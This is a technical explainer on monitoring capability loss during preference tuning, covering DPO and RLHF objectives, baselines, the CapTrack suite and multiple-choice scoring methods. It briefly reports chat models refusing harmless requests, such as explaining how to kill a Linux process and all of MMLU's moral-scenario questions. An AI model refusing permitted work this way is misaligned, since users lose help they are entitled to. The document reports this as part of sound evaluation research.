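# Monitoring for Capability Loss While a Language Model Is Tuned Toward Preferences

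## How preference tuning can weaken skills it does not measure

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce outputs that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. A model may become more helpful in conversation but worse at translating French, and the graphs of the training run can look excellent throughout because nobody computed a score for French. This is a capability regression, which means that the model does worse than its baseline at something the tuning was not meant to change. The baseline is an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) whose scores are used for comparison. People who monitor a run for regressions test the model on other tasks during tuning, and they need to know how far to trust those tests.

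### From pretraining to preference tuning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law.

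Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce good answers to prompts. This teaches it the question-and-answer format. In preference tuning, developers then train the model on comparisons between whole answers, where one answer is judged better than another. Lambert says preference tuning mostly changes the model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

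That order was the widely accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out, but current recipes are more complicated. Tülu 3, an open recipe, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts whose answers a program can check. For several of the models Lambert covers, developers also train around ten specialist models and distil them into one. So preference tuning is only one of several stages that could cause a regression.

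Preference tuning itself has two main forms. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts by fitting a reward model. For a prompt $x$, a person compares two answers and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, gives each answer a number, and developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

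Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collected comparisons and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when winners get clearly higher rewards than losers. The language model, written $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, then writes answers to prompts from a set $\mathcal{D}$, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

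$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the tuned model can produce text unlike anything the reward model was fitted on, where high rewards no longer go with good answers (overoptimisation).

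The newer form drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model for a reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for the reward and it becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

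$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside the large brackets, the reward margin, measures how much more the tuned model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. It starts at zero because the two models are initially identical, and it rises when training is going well.

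### Three ways a score can fall

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly before tuning and 65 afterwards. The simplest explanation is that tuning overwrote the skill. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on some general skill. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes that loss by roughly the inner product $\langle g, \Delta\theta\rangle$. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the tuning objective. If that gradient points partly against $g$, the step improves the tuning objective but weakens the old skill, and the damage adds up over thousands of such steps. Sun and colleagues do not think this explains every drop in scores, and they also list data curation, badly calibrated refusals and benchmark sensitivity as causes.

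A model may also keep a skill but stop using it. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because, they said, ending a life form is wrong. The models presumably still had the command in their weights. Lambert attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to the training method. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite built around the distinction between having a skill and using it. The suite distinguishes what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about format, tools and the like.

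The remaining possibility is that only the form of the answer has changed. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings. One of the tests was to extract the section number from a passage. Partway through the run, accuracy under strict string matching was 0.616, averaged over eight repeats. It was 0.988 when the grader accepted "1" for "Item 1", so the apparent collapse was a change in how the model wrote section numbers.

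A change of form can still be harmful. If a downstream program needs valid JSON and the model now writes a friendly paragraph, that format break is a real loss to the user, whatever the model still knows. The remedy depends on the kind of loss. A better prompt may bring back a skill the model has stopped using, but it will do much less for one that tuning has destroyed. A single score can't distinguish these cases without further tests, such as regrading the outputs or putting worked examples in the prompt.

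### Why the run's own curves cannot reveal the loss

Every term in the two objectives depends on the prompts in the tuning data. If those prompts contain no French, no term rewards or penalises French translation, including the KL penalty, which is averaged over the same prompts. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so tuning can genuinely lower the loss and raise the reward while making the model worse at translating French.

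In DPO, the loss can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 0.8 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the chosen answer is now about a seventh as likely as it was. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this effect, known as likelihood displacement, to pairs of similar answers, where lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one and the model ends up favouring other responses. According to Lambert, it is not well known how much harm this does in practice.

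In Yuan's run, the margin grew while some capabilities declined, without that complication. The loss included a term to keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling, and they stayed about as likely as before. The margin, computed per token, rose to about 7, and more than 96% of its growth came from making the rejected answers less likely. Scores fell by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on writing tool calls in JSON, and 30 on the "router" task, which requires one of five fixed labels.

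Neither extraction nor routing appeared in the preference data, so lack of coverage can't by itself explain why extraction survived and routing did not. Yuan suspects that routing suffered because a bare label is so unlike the long prose the preference pairs rewarded, but did not test this. The timing makes it hard to judge damage from the margin, since most of the router's loss came while the margin was between 1 and 3, well before it stopped rising. The margin ended at 7, but Yuan measured only about 3 on an unquantised copy of the model (one with its weights at full precision). The results show that a large loss can occur while the margin rises, but the 30 points are no guide to what a typical run loses, because this was one small model with synthetic preferences and only 0.034% of its parameters tuned.

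### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI ran into the problem in 2022, when it tuned GPT-3 with human feedback to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. But plain PPO, even with its KL penalty, had made the model worse on several public benchmarks. These are the scores of the largest models with worked examples in the prompt:

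| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

(The SFT column is not quite the "before" for PPO. The PPO runs began from a separate SFT checkpoint, trained more briefly and with some pretraining text mixed in.)

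The last column is the remedy. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, with $\gamma = 27.8$ setting its weight. They used eight pretraining examples for every episode of reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the result about as well as before. HellaSwag ended up above GPT-3, while translation stayed three points short.

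Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix than mixing in pretraining text, did not work. When the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times the default, DROP and SQuADv2 scores still did not recover, and the reward dropped sharply. They concluded that the pretraining text itself was responsible for the recovery seen with the mix. But when they trained the small model with the mix for twice as long, its scores on the same two benchmarks started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below.

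Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP and the SFT model scored 15.79. With four example passages, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so it still had the knowledge. The 12-point gap arose mostly because the model didn't use the skill without examples or didn't write the short answers needed to score well. PPO's drop to 27.78 in the table is harder to explain this way, since that model had the examples and still did worse. Adding the pretraining mix barely changed the score without examples, which was 15.23.

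### What "alignment tax" has come to mean

Ouyang and colleagues called these regressions an "alignment tax". The name carries an argument about incentives: if aligning a model makes it less capable, people have a reason to use the unaligned one. Sun and colleagues turn the idea into a formula,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}})$$

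where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the weights after pretraining and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the weights after safety training. One number for a whole set of tests can hide a good deal, since a gain on HellaSwag can pay for a loss in translation.

Other papers use the term differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a safety technique as part of the technique's tax. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reserves "safety tax" for damage to reasoning and uses "safety cost" for all the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also applies the term to cases where narrow fine-tuning breaks a model's safety guardrails, which is nearly the reverse of what it meant in 2022.

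When monitoring a training run, it is useful to define "alignment tax" narrowly, as capability lost because of tuning toward preferences or safety. Calling a regression a tax is therefore a claim about its cause, which observing the regression does not establish. Such tuning also does not always reduce capability. Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning with DPO across seven models and found that DPO had milder effects. When applied after instruction tuning, DPO sometimes recovered part of the capability lost in that stage.

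### Four signals and their errors

The reward can't reveal a regression, so detecting one requires other measurements, which are also fallible. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes how either a reward or a benchmark score can improve while the capability behind it remains uncertain.

A signal can fail to show a real regression, which is a miss, or show one that isn't real, which is a false alarm. Thede and colleagues give an example of a miss. They trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data, and its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following rose by 0.4% and 0.7% while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. The collapse that strict matching produced in Yuan's extraction task was a false alarm.

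Four signals do most of the work in practice:

- Likelihood scoring grades a multiple-choice question by which option the model gives the highest probability; it misses failures that appear only when the model has to write, and gives a false alarm when those probabilities shift but the written answer would still be right.
- Generative scoring lets the model write its answer and grades the text, so a rigid grader produces false alarms, while a real loss of skill can go unnoticed if the model has meanwhile got better at the required format.
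- Held-out perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on text kept out of training; the average can bury a loss that affects only a few decisive tokens, and it can rise merely because the model's style has moved away from that of the text.
- KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the outputs have moved on a given set of prompts, which means that a harmless change of tone can make it large and that it can stay small while the model gets worse on prompts outside the set.

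## Choosing the baseline and the skills to watch

All four signals compare the tuned model with an earlier one, and the same result can be a gain or a loss depending on which earlier model is used. The choice of tests matters just as much, because a comparison can only reveal a decline in skills that the tests measure.

### Worse than what?

The usual candidates for the baseline are the pretrained model, the SFT checkpoint from which preference tuning starts, and the previous release, which is the model that users have now. Here are some invented scores for one tuned model and its possible baselines:

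| Test (% correct) | Pretrained model | SFT checkpoint | Previous release | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 35 | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Trivia | 48 | 38 | 45 | 41 |
| Valid JSON | 20 | 90 | 80 | 84 |

The tuned model is better at maths and trivia than the SFT checkpoint but worse at JSON. All three results reverse when the baseline is the previous release.

Both comparisons are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The SFT checkpoint and the tuned model differ only by preference tuning, so the model lost the six points on JSON during that stage, which is where to look for the fault. Preference tuning improved maths, but the new model was already 12 points behind the previous release before that stage began. Users who relied on the previous release for maths are still worse off, so that comparison matters when deciding whether to ship.

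The pretrained model is the hardest baseline to compare fairly, because it needs a different prompt. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting checkpoints across almost 30 combinations of model and training. They had to show the pretrained models worked examples to teach them the answer format, and cut off outputs that ran on into further questions. A tuned model may therefore score higher than a pretrained one only because it is easier to get answers from. Harmon and colleagues think this probably explains the gains they saw from instruction tuning.

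Real runs produce the same reversals as the invented table. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores after each training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 23.7 after SFT, 28.5 after DPO and 25.0 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo 2, its predecessor, had scored 37.2. The finished model is therefore slightly better than its own SFT checkpoint and 12 points worse than the model it replaces. Preference tuning can't be the cause of that gap, since DPO raised the score and the gap was already there after SFT. (The two releases also grew from different pretrained models.)

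Keeping a score for every stage also helps. Olmo 3 Think, a sister model that reasons before it answers, scored 83.9 after SFT on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. DPO lowered the score to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0. Anyone who compared only the finished model with the SFT checkpoint would see a five-point gain and miss the three-point drop during the preference stage.

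The best default baseline for a preference-tuning run is the exact checkpoint the run started from, tested with the same prompts and grader as the tuned model. Using the exact checkpoint matters because a published SFT score can belong to a different one, as with InstructGPT.

### The skills that CapTrack covers

According to Thede and colleagues, most earlier studies of forgetting looked mainly at factual knowledge. CapTrack covers much more, in three groups:

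| Group | What it measures | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted ideally | Knowledge, reasoning, reading a passage, keeping to the evidence, coping with reworded questions and other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Answering or refusing, how much information it gives, length and formatting |
| HOW | How the model executes instructions | Obeying constraints, valid JSON, tool calls, consistency over several turns, long inputs, citations |

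The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks, some of them altered. For example, Thede and colleagues had another model reword questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, to see whether accuracy held up. They also required some answers as JSON with particular fields. The suite has about 19,300 samples, which is small for its range, because they shortened the large benchmarks (MMLU-Pro went from 12,000 questions to 1,000). The subsets listed in the paper add up to 14,541, and the reworded and reformatted copies may make up the rest.

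Thede and colleagues express each result as a percentage change from the baseline and sort the falls into bands: none (less than 1%), minor (1 to 5%), moderate (5 to 10%), major (10 to 20%) and catastrophic (more than 20%). The band therefore depends on the model's starting score as well as the points it lost. A five-point fall is moderate for a model that started at 80 (a 6% loss) but catastrophic for one that started at 20 (a 25% loss). Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes stronger models look more stable, so the raw points are worth reporting next to the band.

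They applied the suite to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters, after further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its multilingual score, which covers school maths problems in ten languages and questions about passages in six, fell by 16.4%, a major loss. This is the clearest example of what a narrow suite can miss, because a developer who ran only the two better-known tests, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, would not have seen the loss.

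An average over all the benchmarks can hide losses in particular skills. Thede and colleagues found that models whose overall average had hardly moved often had substantial losses in one group of skills. Testing one skill is also a poor substitute for testing another, because the median absolute correlation between changes in pairs of skills across their runs was only 0.21. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved maths but caused the most forgetting in culture and general knowledge, so a suite made up mostly of maths tests would have shown mainly the improvement.

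### How DPO compared with supervised tuning

Thede and colleagues trained the models with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. SFT did far more damage than DPO. On legal data, it cut the Llama models' multilingual scores by 29.4% and their consistency over several turns by 16.6%.

In the main runs, DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's, which might have explained why DPO did less harm. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods. SFT still caused an average loss of 12.7%, compared with between 2 and 3% for DPO.

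It also doesn't look as if DPO simply taught the models less. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, five of the seven models did better after DPO than after SFT. On medical questions from patients, a judge model preferred the DPO models' answers to the original models' answers between 69% and 89% of the time. For the SFT models, the range was 9% to 42%. (The medical test favours DPO, whose training data included preferences of just this kind.)

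When DPO followed SFT, the Llama models' instruction-following score recovered from 13.5% below the baseline to 1.7% below it. This is encouraging, but Thede and colleagues caution that some of the recovery could be superficial, for instance if the model scores higher by padding its answers.

DPO on its own also caused losses. Multilingual scores fell by about 9% in some model families, the Qwen models got 5.3% worse at using tools, and the Llama models became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. In a preliminary experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, three models lost about 4% on average, and Llama had larger losses in following instructions and keeping to a format.

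Each baseline in the study was a released chat model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and DPO used that same model as its reference. The study therefore measures how much capability a finished model loses when it is adapted further. It is much weaker evidence about the first round of preference tuning after SFT, the stage where Olmo 3 Think lost three points on IFEval.

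### When a change of style is a loss

Some of the largest drops in CapTrack are changes of style. After SFT on legal data, the Gemma models' verbosity fell by 39.3% and their use of bullet points, tables and emojis fell by 46.5%. Both drops count as catastrophic in the severity bands, but a lawyer may well prefer a short answer without emojis. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be good or bad depending on how the model is used.

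Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. In one test, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens, including the question, from a long prompt and measured how often the model tried to respond rather than refusing. The Gemma models' score fell by 54.9% after SFT. Asking the user for the question would be more helpful than refusing, but it's odd to treat a refusal as a lost skill when there was no question to answer.

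It is more useful to check whether the change of style also removes content. CapTrack includes a measure called coverage, the share of the main claims in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the answers get shorter and coverage stays the same, the change is a matter of taste. But after SFT, coverage fell by 18.5% for Gemma and 14.1% for Llama, so those models were leaving information out.

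It therefore makes sense to track style separately from capability scores, and to call a change of style a regression only if the answers also get less complete or less accurate. The exception is a style the user needs, such as a fixed output format. Deciding in advance which styles matter prevents a developer from explaining away an awkward result.

### Anthropic's brevity instruction

A change that seems to affect only length can also damage a seemingly unrelated skill. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The new model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic therefore added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

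Internal tests ran for several weeks and showed no regressions, so Anthropic shipped the instruction on April 16. By then, users were complaining about Claude Code's quality, partly because of two earlier, unrelated changes. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 and concluded that, combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality.

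This change affected only the prompt, not the model's weights, so the case is not evidence that preference tuning damages coding. Weeks of good test results gave false confidence because the original set did not include the evaluation that later showed the drop. The 3% figure has no error estimate, and a broader suite is more likely to show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when scores on the same evaluation fall for two models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

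The same thing could happen in a tuning run. Preference tuning often changes the length and tone of answers, and a developer who expects only those changes may not test for any others.

### Building the suite

Running every test at every checkpoint would take too much compute. Ettinger and colleagues found that evaluation used 10 to 20% of their compute while they developed their training recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model. The practical solution is to split the capability suite, the fixed set of tests used only to watch for regressions, into a small part that runs often during training and a large part that runs on the baseline and then on the few checkpoints that might be released.

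The small part should include the skills that users depend on most and those that CapTrack found most fragile, such as other languages and consistency over several turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough while changes have large effects, but a mature system needs more tasks to detect smaller effects. Anthropic also recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it should not. If the suite checks only that the model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything will pass.

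One way to choose the small part is to group similar tests and take one from each group. For watching a run, it is safer to group tests by whether their scores fell together in earlier runs than by whether they rank models in a similar order. Ettinger and colleagues used similarity of ranking to group tests for their base-model suite, drawing on 23,000 scores from 70 models. This works well for comparing finished models, but when one model is tuned, its scores on two tests that rank models alike can still change differently. The weak correlations in CapTrack suggest that this is common.

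Developers should also hold out some tests during development. Each time they choose a learning rate or a data mix because it scores well on the suite, the suite becomes a little more like a training target. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes dividing OLMo 2's post-training tests into a development set and an unseen set. For the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and ran them only after the release.

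Test items must stay out of the training data, or the model can memorise the answers and keep its score while the skill declines. Ettinger and colleagues compared their post-training data with the tests in sequences of eight tokens, and removed any training example that contained at least half of a test item's sequences. This filter will miss paraphrases and translations.

It also does nothing about pretraining, where the model may already have seen the item. In that case, the scores from before and after tuning are both contaminated. Comparing them can miss a real loss if the model keeps a memorised answer while the skill behind it declines, or raise a false alarm if tuning erases the answer but leaves the skill intact. Newly written items based on recent failures avoid most of this problem.

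A test can also be too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found 29 with high or very high saturation, meaning the scores of the top five models were too close to separate reliably. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 were private. However, this measure concerns the best models, and a small model may still have plenty of room to rise or fall on a test that no longer separates them, so the baseline's own score is a better guide to whether a test is too easy than the benchmark's reputation.

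*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) combines difficulty and contamination in one expression for how well a test item separates stronger models from weaker ones. With $d$ for the item's difficulty, it is

$$\phi(d - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $c$ is the capability of the best current models and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or become a target for developers. The function $\phi$ is small for items far below the models' level. For a tuning run, $c$ should be the capability of the baseline.

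A loss of skill is harder to detect on very easy items. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(c - d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c$ is the model's skill and $d$ is the item's difficulty, and tuning lowers $c$ by 0.5. On easy items with $c - d = 4$, accuracy falls from 98.2% to 97.1%, about one point. On items with $c - d = 0$, it falls from 50% to 38%. Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, which partly offsets the smaller drop, but detecting the loss equally well would still take about 11 times as many of the easy items.

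This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that regression tests should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Such tests catch sudden breakage well because almost any failure is a surprise, so they belong in the small part of the suite. But they are poor at detecting gradual decline, which affects harder items sooner.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem, since a model can't lose a skill it never had. Harmon and colleagues give a formula for the most a model could forget on a multiple-choice test. If the model scores $a$ on questions with $k$ options and guesses at random when it doesn't know, the share it knows is $(ka - 1)/(k - 1)$. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions knows only 20% of the answers, so even if tuning wiped out all that knowledge, the score would fall only to the 25% expected from guessing.

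## Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood

Some of the most widely used capability tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question), give the model a fixed list of answers to choose from. The grading method that takes the least compute is likelihood scoring, which counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This works as long as the model would have written the same answer. Preference tuning changes how models begin their answers, so it can make the most probable option differ from what the model would write.

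### How to compute the score

In letter scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice and marks it right or wrong.

The evaluator can instead score the text of each option. For an option made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the score is

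$$\log P(\text{option}\mid\text{question}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(t_j\mid \text{question}, t_{<j})$$

where $t_{<j}$ stands for the option's earlier tokens. Each term is negative, so long options tend to get lower totals. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of pretraining, corrects for this on four of its 15 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, by dividing the total by the number of characters in the option.

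Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the model assigns a log-probability of −6 to "It is cold" and −9 to "It is less dense than water". The wrong answer has the higher total. Dividing each total by the option's length, 10 and 27 characters, gives −0.60 and −0.33, so the right answer now scores higher.

Whether a test scores the option letters or the option text can determine whether tuning seems to have helped. *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension* (Wei, Chen and Luo, 2024) compared several versions of likelihood scoring on 24 models and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. When scored by letter, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 47.5 and Meta's chat version of it averaged 57.7. When scored by length-normalised option text, they averaged 55.1 and 55.8.

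According to Wei and colleagues, letter scoring tests both a model's knowledge of the subject and its understanding of the multiple-choice format. Most of the ten-point gain therefore probably came from understanding the format better. Later tuning could similarly produce a ten-point loss by making the model less inclined to answer with a bare letter.

### Why teams use it

Letter scoring takes only one pass of the question through the network, and text scoring takes about one per option. A written answer of 300 tokens takes 300 sequential steps. A developer can therefore run thousands of likelihood-scored questions at every checkpoint with the same compute as a much smaller written test.

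The score also has no sampling noise, since the evaluator reads the probabilities directly instead of drawing an answer at random. It still depends on which questions are in the test. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level maths, uses likelihood scoring partly for this reason and partly to avoid written answers, which a rigid grader can mark incorrectly.

Likelihood scoring also works on base (pretrained) models. As *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out, these models generally can't write well-structured answers, but they assign probabilities. The same test can therefore be run on the pretrained model, the SFT checkpoint and the tuned model.

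Some evaluators have stopped scoring by likelihood. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has models write their answers instead, because probabilities aren't available for several commercial models and because tokenisation and length normalisation can bias likelihood scores. Developers tuning their own model have access to its probabilities, but these biases can still affect their results.

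### A miss and a false alarm

Here are some invented probabilities for the first token of an answer, before and after tuning. The right answer is B.

| First token | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.037 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The total probability on the four letters has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, but B is still the most probable letter, so the model's answer is marked correct both times. Dividing each letter's probability by that total doesn't reveal the drop either, because B's share is 74% before and after. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both the raw probability and this normalised one, and notes that normalising removes the probability on tokens other than letters.

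This counts as a miss if the model now refuses or reasons its way to C, because the score has hidden a real regression. If the model writes "The correct answer is B", nothing is lost. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenario" subject. Its written answers received no credit, but letter scoring still recorded choices for it.

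DPO could plausibly cause this sort of shift through likelihood displacement, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes as probability moving to responses outside the training pairs. Likelihood scoring can miss this shift, as the reward margin does, because both only compare listed answers with one another.

The same change in style can cause a false alarm. Suppose the tuned model opens with "Sure" 97% of the time and then correctly writes that the answer is B. At the first token, A has a probability of 0.004 and B has 0.003. The evaluator marks the model wrong because A is more likely than B, even though the model would almost never open with A. The letters' small probabilities may also reflect a preference for certain letters or positions, a known bias that *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found to be especially strong in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

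Wei and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which counts an answer as correct only if the right letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. This would catch the shift in the table, but it would also fail a model that opens with "The correct answer is". A better approach is to keep the ordinary score and record the letters' total probability next to it. If that total collapses, there is reason to read some of the model's written answers.

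### First-token answers against written answers

In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how often the two methods disagree. They asked six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, and used a trained classifier to find the choice in each written answer. In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma-7b:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
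|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama2 70b | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama2 13b | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2 7b | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 7b | 56.8% | 50.8 | 30.2 |

For Llama2 7b, the two methods chose different answers on half the questions, yet their accuracies were only six points apart. Many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, or have offset each other in the accuracy totals. A small gap in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that likelihood scoring reproduces the answers a model actually gives.

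Gemma usually began its response by repeating the word "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Llama2 opens with a space, so its letter was the second. Reading the letter from these positions made the likelihood-based answers slightly more stable under changes to the question, but still less stable than the written ones.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also describes likelihood scoring as less sensitive to the order of the options. The follow-up found that letter scoring was more sensitive to order than written answers were in most of the models it tested. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama2 7b's first-token answers had an entropy of 1.04 bits, compared with 0.68 for its written answers. (An entropy of zero means the model always gave the same answer.) For Mistral, the two entropies were equal.

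These studies compare methods on finished models, but a monitor needs to know whether the methods agree about a *change*. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, tested both base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, which makes it possible to check. These are their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, with the base model first and the chat model second:

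| Model | Written answer | Letter | Option sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.3 → 60.5 | 43.1 → 55.7 | 27.9 → 27.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 54.4 → 50.9 | 49.0 → 46.1 | 27.7 → 28.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 57.0 → 55.6 | 52.2 → 35.8 | 30.2 → 34.6 |

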